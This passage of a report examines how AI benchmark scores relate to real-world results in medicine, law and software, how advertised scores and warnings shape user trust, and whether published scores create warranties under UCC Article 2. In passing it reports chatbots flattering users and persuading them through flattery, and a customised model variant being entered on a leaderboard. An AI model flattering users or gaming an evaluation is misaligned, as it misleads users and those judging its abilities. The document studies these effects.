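Many developers test chatbots on simulated patients, which are cheaper than people. Bean and colleagues tried this too, using a second language model to play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and finding a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. But their scores were poor predictors of human results. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on the course of action, real participants scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated scores had no predictive value.

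Some objections to the study are reasonable. In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the computer scientist Ute Schmid calls the "model alone" figures somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models probably wrote those queries. The 95% figure does describe a model that received a doctor's tidy account of the case. But the comparison with the control group, which shows that the chatbots didn't help, doesn't depend on that figure. The participants were also pretending to be ill, without the worry that real symptoms bring, and the scenarios covered common conditions that many people can recognise without a chatbot.

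The biggest limitation is that all three models are now old, as the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would also benefit or the gap between benchmark scores and users' results would only widen.

### Newer medical models

Tests of newer models have mostly left out the human user, so they can't settle whether exam scores predict performance in practice. They do show that exam-style testing can overestimate or underestimate that performance.

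OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, under 16 sets of conditions. The chatbot recommended less urgent care than required in 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

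Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test treated the chatbot like an exam candidate, since it had to choose one of four letters, could not ask clarifying questions and had instructions that limited its use of medical knowledge. They partly repeated the test with 17 scenarios and five newer models (GPT-5.2, two Claude models and two Gemini models). The models did 6.4 points better when given patient-style messages than under the exam rules. That is a good reason not to read the 52% as the failure rate of a product in normal use. But 17 scenarios are few, and a researcher's imitation of a patient is likely to be clearer than many real patients, as the simulated patients in Bean's study were.

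*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of clinically acceptable answers, and its answers were the most consistent. All three models still made major safety errors, mostly in urgent and high-risk cases.

The evidence closest to real use comes from a small clinic study of Google's chatbot. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six. No stops in 98 conversations is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The study took place at one hospital, received funding from Google's parent company and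 had no comparison group. Taking a history is also a narrower task than advising someone at home on what to do.

A better design would measure each person with and without help. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes one in which each participant answers a diagnosis and urgency question unaided, then answers it again after consulting either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. Comparing the two answers separates what the tool adds from what the person already knew.

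### Legal research and software

Test scores can also differ from performance in practice outside medicine. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law. One is a widely used model for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own validation, but in hospitals missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. Because the paper collects documented problems, it can't show how common they are among all AI products, but it does show that they aren't limited to chatbots.

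The best-known test in law is *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its AI research tool. This tool and its competitors at Thomson Reuters write answers from what they find in a legal database, which ought to stop them from inventing cases. The researchers asked the tools just over 200 legal questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The LexisNexis tool hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on about 33%. A version of GPT-4, whose bar exam result OpenAI had advertised a year earlier, hallucinated on about 43% without a legal database.

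The database clearly helped, but the advertisement was still false. Legal research also involves tasks that a multiple-choice bar question doesn't test. The exam supplies four options, one of them correct, and requires no citation. Some of the Stanford questions rested on a false premise, which the tool had to reject. Error rates in everyday research may be lower, because the researchers included such questions deliberately.

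Later results are more favourable to AI. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three legal research products and ChatGPT had outscored a group of lawyers on about 200 research questions. Vals AI did not test the LexisNexis and Westlaw tools, so its results don't show how much those two have improved.

In software, the score often comes from SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs automated tests on its fix. In March 2026 the research group METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into such a project, to review AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, for reasons that included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. METR adjusted this figure for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are, because the maintainers also rejected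 about a third of the human-written fixes that the projects had accepted.

The AI systems in METR's study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each. A human programmer would have received comments and tried again, and an AI system in normal use can do the same. METR therefore did not treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. The result still means that "solves 70% of real software issues" is a poor description of a 70% score.

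### The clinics in Nairobi

The strongest evidence that a high-scoring model can help in practice comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that had failed to help people in Bean's study.

AI Consult works in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. Whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record to the model along with local treatment guidelines. The model returns green for no concerns, yellow for a warning the clinician may open or ignore, or red for a pop-up the clinician must read before continuing, but the clinician makes every decision.

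*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, roughly a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error.

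Seven of the authors worked at OpenAI. The reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down, so a tool that prompts fuller notes can reduce the errors they see without improving care as much. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes in the same network. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The two groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure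 in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group, but the 95% interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The trial did not rule out an effect either, because treatment failure was too rare. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% with the usual 80% probability would take about 10,800 patients in each group, even if patients' results were independent, and the trial had fewer than half that many. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

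The quality of the work did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan when the clinical officer had used the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while running the model cost about 4 cents per patient.

Even in these clinics, clinicians fully followed the model's advice in only 19.5% of cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%, although experts rated about 92% of the 1,000 red alerts they reviewed as safe and appropriate.

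Two other trials found benefits for patients who used AI tools themselves. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial in which people using a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. The waiting list offered no treatment, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped or whether any attention would have. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) covers a tool for people deciding whether they need a doctor. Its users became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of healthcare. Bean's participants got no help from their chatbots on nearly the same task, but this tool was built for it.

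### What separates the cases

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring what they call utility, which is the change a system makes to a person's ability to reach a goal:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

$C$ is the person's capability, and $C_{\text{before}}$ can be the capability of the same person, or a similar one, without the system. For GPT-4o, $U$ was negative when members of the public tried to name a medical condition and positive when clinical officers in Nairobi wrote treatment plans. The studies used different releases of the model, but no single exam score for GPT-4o could have predicted both the loss and the gain.

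Part of the difference comes from the user. A clinical officer knows which symptoms matter and routinely writes them down, whereas Bean's participants often left them out. But expertise isn't enough. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model only slightly outperformed those without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

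The task also matters. Bean's participants had to work out the diagnosis from a list of mostly incorrect suggestions, whereas AI Consult checks a plan that a clinician has already made. When it has nothing useful to add, the clinician carries on with that plan, so its failures do less harm.

Penda's experience suggests that much of the remaining difference comes from how the tool fits into the work. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, which they did in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. The team then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The team also had to loosen the rules so that fewer red alerts appeared, because clinicians who saw too many learned to click past them. It chose GPT-4o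 partly for its speed, having found that quick feedback mattered more than the better reasoning of slower models. The effect grew once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. At the American emergency call centre with the translation tool, by contrast, Court and colleagues found no continuing evaluation of whether the tool was speeding up responses as intended.

It also matters which result a company cites. In Nairobi, the effect was clear in the clinicians' records but too small to detect in their patients' health. Those results would give good support to a claim that a tool "improves documentation and treatment plans," but not to a claim that it "improves patient outcomes."

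A newer model might recover much of what Bean's participants left out by asking better questions, and might recover more by offering a single well-explained suggestion. Trials have trouble keeping up with new models. The Oxford study and the Nairobi trial both appeared about a year or more after their data collection ended, when the models they tested were already out of date. Collecting the data can be quick and inexpensive, even though the Oxford Internet Institute, in its announcement of Bean's study, compares the testing it wants for medical chatbots to clinical trials of new medicines. Bean and colleagues collected theirs in less than eight weeks and paid each of the 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total.

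## Do people trust an AI system more because of its scores?

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well people do with a chatbot, which matters more if the scores influence users. In experiments, people follow a system's answers more often when they are shown a high accuracy figure. The effect is modest, and most of it disappears once they see how the system performs. Nobody seems to have run the experiment closest to AI marketing, which would show a benchmark claim to some users of a chatbot and not to others.

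Trust and reliance need separate measurements because one can change without the other. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice of action. (Lawyers also use "reliance" to mean a buyer's acting on a seller's statement.) Researchers usually ask people to rate their trust, and they measure reliance by counting how often people take the system's advice. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows readers the evidence behind an AI's answers about scientific papers. When the 26 participants used the tool, their reported trust in the model was 0.44 standard deviations lower, but their reliance on it was not significantly lower. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in behaviour.

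### Telling people an accuracy figure

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an experiment in which 1,994 online workers in the United States guessed the outcomes of forty real speed dates. After each guess, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of daters. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions on the forty dates, so the groups differed only in what they had read about accuracy.

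People who saw 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than people who saw 60%, 70% or no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched and about 5% of the variation in the trust they reported. People who saw no figure behaved much like those who saw 60% or 70%, so publishing a mediocre score did not detectably reduce how often people switched. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference either.

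After twenty dates, all participants saw that the model had been right 80% of the time. Over the next twenty dates, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching and 0.8% of the variation in trust.

Yin and colleagues then varied the model's actual performance. In a second experiment with 757 people, whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90% had no detectable effect on trust after participants saw the model get only 55% right, but it still had an effect after they saw the model get everything right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap of 50% against 90%, and the stated figure affected trust even after the poor performance. People also seemed to compare the model with themselves, trusting it more if it had beaten them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A company that overstates its model's accuracy may therefore lose trust that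 the model would otherwise have earned.

Later studies also mostly find that people notice such figures. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises a study in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than the confidence level attached to each prediction. But a good score doesn't always persuade people to follow an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI had been about 76% accurate, then got only 49.8% of the answers right after seeing its predictions. They could have done much better by copying the AI if it did as well as its record. The more confident participants were in their own answer, the less likely they were to change it. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

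These figures described accuracy on the task at hand, whereas a bar exam score in a launch post is more like a credential. The nearest experiments on credentials use labels such as "doctor". In one experiment in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 100 people rated medical answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect overall, although they changed how trustworthy some answers seemed. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that an "AI" label lowered trust by 0.15 points compared with a label naming human professionals, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The writing mattered at least as much, since among texts labelled as AI, those written by a language model scored 3.78 for trust and those written by a person scored 3.56.

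### From a hard exam to an easy task

An advertised exam result affects a user's decisions mainly through what the user infers about the system's performance on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, including law and arithmetic.

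For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their beliefs. When they did, the pattern was regular enough for a small language model to predict. People were more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer (a predicted 46% chance) than after a right one (32%). Companies advertise the successes, so their readers don't see the mistakes, which are more informative.

These beliefs matter because people choose which questions to ask. Dhar and colleagues' average, in the previous section, treats the mix of tasks as fixed. Vafa and colleagues let it depend on the model:

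$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

$h(x \mid f)$ is the share of people's questions to model $f$ that are question $x$, and $t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user who understands the first model gives it only arithmetic, and all of its answers are right. Impressed by the second model's advanced calculus, the same user gives it all three kinds of question in equal numbers, and 67% of its answers are right. The second model can do more, but this user gets more wrong answers from it.

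Vafa and colleagues compared the performance of eight real AI models with people's beliefs about them, as predicted by the researchers' model of human judgement. For users who rely on an AI model whenever they think it is more likely than not to be right, the predicted beliefs matched GPT-4 best. For users who want to be 99% sure, they matched GPT-4 worst, because they were overconfident about it. However, the scores in the 99% case were very close, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from zero to one. All eight models are now old.

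In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offer an explanation for the overconfidence. People reasonably expect someone who solves a hard problem to solve easier ones, and they expect the same of AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT.

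Participants in the experiment expected otherwise. For every 10-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, they lowered their forecast of a person's success by about 6.5 points and their forecast of ChatGPT's by about 3.2. They also raised their estimate of ChatGPT more after it solved a problem that is hard for humans, and lowered it more after it failed an easy one. If people judge this way, passing a professional exam is close to the best advertisement a model can have, because few other successes seem to them such strong evidence that it can do easier work.

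Experience doesn't fully correct the inference. In a second experiment, the AI was better than people at hard problems (66% against 23%) and worse at easy ones (66% against 78%). Participants chose between the two 60 times and saw the result each time. At the end, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". These groups had only 59 and 58 people, but the difference is large.

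Judging an AI by human standards can also hurt its reputation. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot, some of which were strange by human standards, such as recommending baby food when asked about car seats. Fewer parents chose a link to the chatbot after the strange errors than after the understandable ones (39% against 49%), although most of its answers were good. Similarly, raters in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) took off about 30 points when the AI missed a barely visible person near the tracks, and about 12 more when the person was easy to see.

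Other studies find that people who think an AI is good at one task tend to expect it to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants use one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points higher that participants estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, unrelated task. Within each task, they learned from results at about half the rate that ideal statistical reasoning prescribes, and their beliefs about the AI's accuracy largely determined whether they accepted its output.

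Nobody has tested whether reading about a score affects people the way seeing a good performance does. If it does, a similar share of the effect might carry over to tasks unrelated to the exam. Current models solve easy problems that GPT-3.5 failed, so inferring from a good performance that a model will do well on other tasks probably leads to fewer mistakes now than it did with GPT-3.5.

### What warnings do

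Chatbots usually display a short notice that they can make mistakes. Contract law determines whether such a notice limits a seller's legal promises, but several experiments have measured how warnings affect users.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two hard questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many beans were in two photographed jars. After a first attempt, participants saw advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had arranged for this advice to be good about as often as bad. One group also saw a sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information" with every piece of advice.

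On the law school questions, the warning helped people tell good advice from bad. They followed right advice 71% of the time instead of 66%, and wrong advice 44% of the time instead of 56%. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.17 to 1.62, where 1 means following both equally often. Still, their final answers were not significantly more accurate, and on the jars the warning didn't significantly improve the ratio. Bo and colleagues expect people who see the warning every day to learn to ignore it.

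*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger experiment with even smaller effects. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that tended to take their side, and some saw a permanent banner above the chat. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. Warnings about its flattery lowered trust in its performance by 0.11 standard deviations, so the average warned person still trusted it more than about 46% of unwarned people did. These warnings had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. Going by its title, a randomised trial cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

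A developer therefore can't assume that a warning in small print will cancel any trust a headline score adds. No experiment here showed people a score and a warning together.

### Fluent answers, experience and brand

Some of the trust in chatbots comes from conversation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that had been instructed to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

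When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success.

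Many users are like the group without feedback. The emergency dispatchers whom Court and colleagues visited, for example, mostly couldn't check the translations they were reading. An advertised score may influence such users for longer than it did in Yin's experiment, where the feedback screen came after twenty predictions.

Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell only when people saw errors. In their last experiment, participants followed chatbots' advice 83% of the time and human advisers' advice 65% of the time. That leaves little room for an advertisement to raise trust further, at least on questions like these. But participants may have trusted chatbots partly because of years of news about AI passing exams, and an experiment that starts after they have seen that news can't isolate its effect.

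Explanations have a similar effect to conversation. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*).

The effect of personal experience on trust is harder to interpret outside the laboratory. De Duro and Veltri (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, found that people who had never used a language model trusted these models less than users did. Use may build trust, or trusting people may be quicker to try the product. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants with more trust in chatbots and more familiarity with them gave fewer correct answers when the chatbot was wrong.

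There is little evidence on how brand affects trust in AI systems. Yin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The choices depended most on the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, so both a model's source and its score can influence which one people choose. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) predicts that users will take a university logo on a chatbot as a sign of approval and become less cautious.

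Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Defines "Best"?* that rankings shape public perceptions of quality, but their own user study involved ten practitioners and didn't measure trust. In the LMArena votes they analysed, over 1,000 prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there", and voters still chose a winner in 79% of those cases. A high rank may therefore partly reflect voters' taste in style, or chance, which readers then take as evidence of ability.

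### The missing experiment

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that strong benchmark results may lead practitioners to expect similar gains on untested tasks. This is a prediction, though research on generalization makes it plausible. Jones and colleagues note that studies of persuasion by language models have not systematically varied a model's stated or observed accuracy, or its exam results.

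A suitable experiment would give everyone the same chatbot and change only the text they read first:

| Group | Text before the chat |
|---|---|
| A | The product's name |
| B | "Our most capable model yet" |
| C | "Scores 90% on a medical licensing exam" |
| D | The same score, plus a sentence saying that the test used written exam questions and no real patients |

Participants would first estimate how accurate the chatbot is on exam questions, everyday health questions and an unrelated task such as planning a trip. They would then answer questions of all three kinds, see prepared advice that is wrong half the time, and decide whether to change their answers. The researchers would count separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, because a score that raises both equally doesn't help people judge the answers. Giving half the participants feedback would show how quickly the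 advertisement's effect fades. Showing some participants a famous company's name and others an invented one would separate the effect of the score from that of the brand.

An experiment would need about 1,560 independent decisions per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often people follow wrong advice. Collecting several decisions from each person would reduce the number of participants needed, but not proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

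Comparing C with B would show what the score adds to ordinary praise. If people in group C followed more wrong advice on everyday health questions than people in group B, the exam result would have misled them about a task the exam never tested. Comparing D with C would show whether one honest sentence prevents that.

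## When does a published score become a warranty?

On one reading of Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a published score can bind the company that published it even if the score never changed anyone's opinion of the product. Article 2 is a model statute on sales of goods that every US state except Louisiana has enacted, with small variations. Section 2-313 covers express warranties, which sellers create through their own statements, descriptions and samples.

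### How a seller creates a warranty

The simplest way for a seller to create a warranty is to state a fact about the goods. The New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014) covers any "affirmation of fact or promise" that a seller makes to a buyer, if it relates to the goods and becomes part of the "basis of the bargain". OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* notes a case in which the seller of a hay baler had said that it was only two years old and had seen only one year's use. These statements were warranties because they mattered to the deal.

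Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*, a seller can also create a warranty by describing the goods or by showing a sample or model. (Here "model" means a specimen for buyers to inspect, not an AI model.) The seller doesn't have to use the word "guarantee" or intend to give a warranty, so a company can give one in a launch post that its staff thought of as publicity.

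Courts often follow the code's official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes alongside its own version of the code. According to the comments, technical specifications can describe goods more exactly than ordinary language can. A hospital that attaches a system card to its purchase contract could argue that the tables of scores describe what it is buying. But under the comments, courts should also read merchants' descriptions in light of trade usage, and professional AI buyers know that a score depends on the test setup.

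A benchmark run is also a little like a sample, since the buyer judges the whole product from a small part of its work. The comments require a seller who shows a sample from existing stock to draw it fairly. Meta's use of a customised Llama 4 variant on LMArena would be hard to defend by that standard. But a seller may also show something merely to "suggest" what the goods are like. A launch demo probably does only that, because customers write their own prompts and get different answers.

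### Must the buyer have seen the score?

The statute that the code replaced required the buyer to have relied on the seller's statement. The code's drafters replaced that requirement with "basis of the bargain", which they did not define. They explain in their comments that a buyer need not show any particular reliance, and that a seller needs "clear affirmative proof" to keep a statement out of the deal.

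Some courts still require a buyer to have relied on an advertisement before they treat it as a warranty, while others don't. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1990), a smoker's case against a cigarette maker, a federal appeals court took a middle position. It required proof that the smoker had known of the advertisement. The court would then presume that the advertisement was part of the bargain unless the company proved that she hadn't believed it.

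New York's highest court was more generous to a doubtful buyer the same year, in *CBS v. Ziff-Davis*. CBS had questioned the profit figures for some magazines it was buying but completed the purchase anyway. The court let it enforce the seller's warranty because CBS had paid for a promise that the figures were right, even if it doubted them. The case involved the sale of a business, but courts have also applied its reasoning to disputes over goods.

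The choice of rule decides which subscribers could sue over a false score:

| Subscriber | Comments read broadly | Buyer must have known | Buyer must have relied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the product because of the score | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Saw the score but would have bought anyway | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| First heard of the score after paying | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |

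Whether a buyer must have seen the score is disputed, and the answer depends on what a warranty is. If it is a term of the contract, buyers should be able to enforce it without having read it, as they can with the small print. A good score may also raise the price for everyone, including people who never saw it, which is an economic reason to let them enforce it. If a warranty is closer to a misleading statement, someone who had never heard of the score wasn't misled, and enforcing it would give them a windfall. The code's requirement that the seller make the statement "to the buyer" fits this second view better.

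Subscriptions complicate the last row of the table. Under the comments, a statement the seller makes after the sale can still become part of the contract as a modification. A monthly subscriber also decides again, or at least pays again, each month, so a score published in June might be part of the bargain by July.

### Praise and particular purposes

Under section 2-313, a statement that gives only the goods' value, or only the seller's opinion or commendation, creates no warranty. Lawyers call such statements puffery. CEB's *AI Washing*, a 2026 guide from a California legal publisher, treats "innovative" and "groundbreaking" as puffery, but "98% accurate" as potentially a statement of fact.

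Courts can treat even a checkable number as puffery. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes a New York ruling that did so for a car dealer's claim of "over 3000 vehicles in stock". In *On Puffery* (2019), Harvard law professor Tushnet criticises judges for basing such rulings on guesses about which claims consumers ignore. Tushnet would reserve the label for claims whose truth is too hard to evaluate in court. By that standard, a percentage on a named test is rarely puffery.

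Courts have ruled both ways in investors' lawsuits over AI. The National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes a case in which a federal court in California dismissed claims against a software company, partly because statements such as "we feel good about our ability to compete" were too vague. Delaware's Chancery Court was stricter in 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), its ruling means that companies may be liable for fraud if they falsely present their AI as a working product to attract investment. Neither was a warranty case, but a judge in a warranty case would have to draw a similar line between expressions of confidence and statements of fact.

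Buyers can sometimes claim under an implied warranty instead, which arises without any promise about quality. Under section 2-315, a seller implicitly warrants that goods are fit for a particular purpose only if the seller knows that purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's know-how, as PastPaperHero's *Express and implied warranties in sale of goods contracts* explains. A score in a launch post won't normally create this warranty, because the company doesn't know what each reader wants the product for.

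A sales conversation is different because it can create a warranty that the product suits the buyer's particular purpose. Suppose the emergency call centre that Court and colleagues studied had told its vendor that local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters, and had bought the translation tool on the vendor's recommendation. A tool that read only Devanagari would not have been fit for that purpose, whatever its benchmark scores. Professional sellers also give an implied warranty of merchantability, roughly that goods will do what such goods ordinarily do. Maine law goes further, because the Legislature's *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* treats a merchant's description of consumer goods as an affirmation that they are fit for ordinary purposes.

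### Four advertisements

Even if a paying customer has a valid contract, saw the advertisement, and lives in a state that applies these rules to AI products, what the customer can hold the company to depends on the wording.

"Scored 297 on the bar exam" is a statement of fact about a past event. Read literally, it warrants that the model took the exam and scored 297. If that is true, the company has kept its promise even if the product handles a customer's lease badly. The company would have broken its promise if the graders had miscalculated the total or if a different model had earned the score.

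A customer could argue that the score also describes the product, like a technical specification, and that the version on sale should get about 297 under the same conditions. This is reasonable, because a score is of little use to a buyer if a different product earned it. The argument could matter in practice, since Wang and colleagues found a gap between chatbots' websites and the API. But it would be a much bigger step to read "scored 297" as a promise to do legal work as well as a lawyer who scored 297. To support that reading, the customer would need other words in the advertisement, such as "you won't need a lawyer". Congress has provided that official fuel economy figures for cars create no warranty, but there is no equivalent rule for AI.

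"98% accurate" is a broader promise because it describes the product itself. CEB's guide warns that such a figure may seem to reflect ordinary use when it came from a narrow internal test. If a customer sued, the company would probably argue that the figure referred to the test, and the customer would answer that the company never mentioned a test. A judge or jury would have to decide what the words meant in context.

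The customer would also have to prove the shortfall. Say a law firm checks the tool's work on 50 contracts and finds two errors. That is 96% accuracy, but a tool with a true accuracy of 98% would make at least two errors in 50 about a quarter of the time. If the firm found 25 errors in 500, chance would no longer plausibly explain the shortfall. The contracts would also have to be of the kind the advertisement covered.

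One invented case disproves a company's claim that its product is "hallucination-free." The company's best defence would be to read the phrase narrowly. LexisNexis used the phrase for "linked" citations, so it could argue that it promised only that each link would lead to a real document. The Stanford researchers defined hallucination more broadly, to include citing real cases that didn't support the answer. LexisNexis and a customer could therefore agree about every answer in that study and still disagree about whether there was a breach.

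"A team of PhD-level experts" is the weakest candidate for a warranty. There is no agreed test for "PhD-level", and no reader takes the phrase to mean actual people, so a court could easily call it commendation. The surrounding text could make it more specific, though. If the phrase appeared above a table of scores on graduate science questions, a buyer might fairly read it as a summary of the table. The warranty might then cover only the truth of those scores, which raises the same problem as "scored 297". If it appeared next to "replaces your research analysts", it would be part of a claim that a court can check.

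### Is a subscription a sale of goods?

All of this assumes that Article 2 applies. It covers goods, which the code defines as movable things, but a chatbot subscriber only sends text to the company's computers and gets text back. Courts have often treated software on a disc as goods, but online access looks more like a service or a licence. The code's drafters once proposed excluding "information" from the definition of goods, but the change never became part of the standard text, so courts have had to decide for themselves.

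Many deals mix goods with something else. Under the traditional approach, a court decides which part is the main purpose of the deal and applies Article 2 either to the whole deal or not at all. Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Proposes Adoption of 2022 UCC Amendments for Hybrid Transactions* gives the example of an air conditioning system whose installation costs more than the equipment. If labour is the main purpose, the buyer gets no Article 2 warranty, even on the equipment.

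In 2022 the code's sponsors proposed a new rule for such mixed deals, but each state has to enact it separately. The Oklahoma Bar Journal defines a "hybrid transaction" as a sale of goods combined with services, a lease of other goods, or a sale, lease or licence of property that isn't goods. If the goods predominate, Article 2 generally governs the whole deal, according to a Washington State Legislature summary. If they don't, it governs only the part that concerns goods. The air conditioner's buyer would then have a warranty on the equipment even if most of the bill was for labour.

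The rules for hybrid transactions are of limited help to AI buyers because an ordinary chatbot subscription includes no goods. The sale of a laptop or medical device with an AI assistant is a hybrid transaction. If the device is the main purchase, a buyer can argue that Article 2 also covers an advertised score for the assistant. If the software is the main purchase, the warranty would cover the device but probably not the score.

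A court might treat a chatbot as a product for one legal purpose but not for another. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a federal court in Florida accepted in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot app may be a product under product liability law. That law determines who pays for injuries, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a subscription is a sale of goods.

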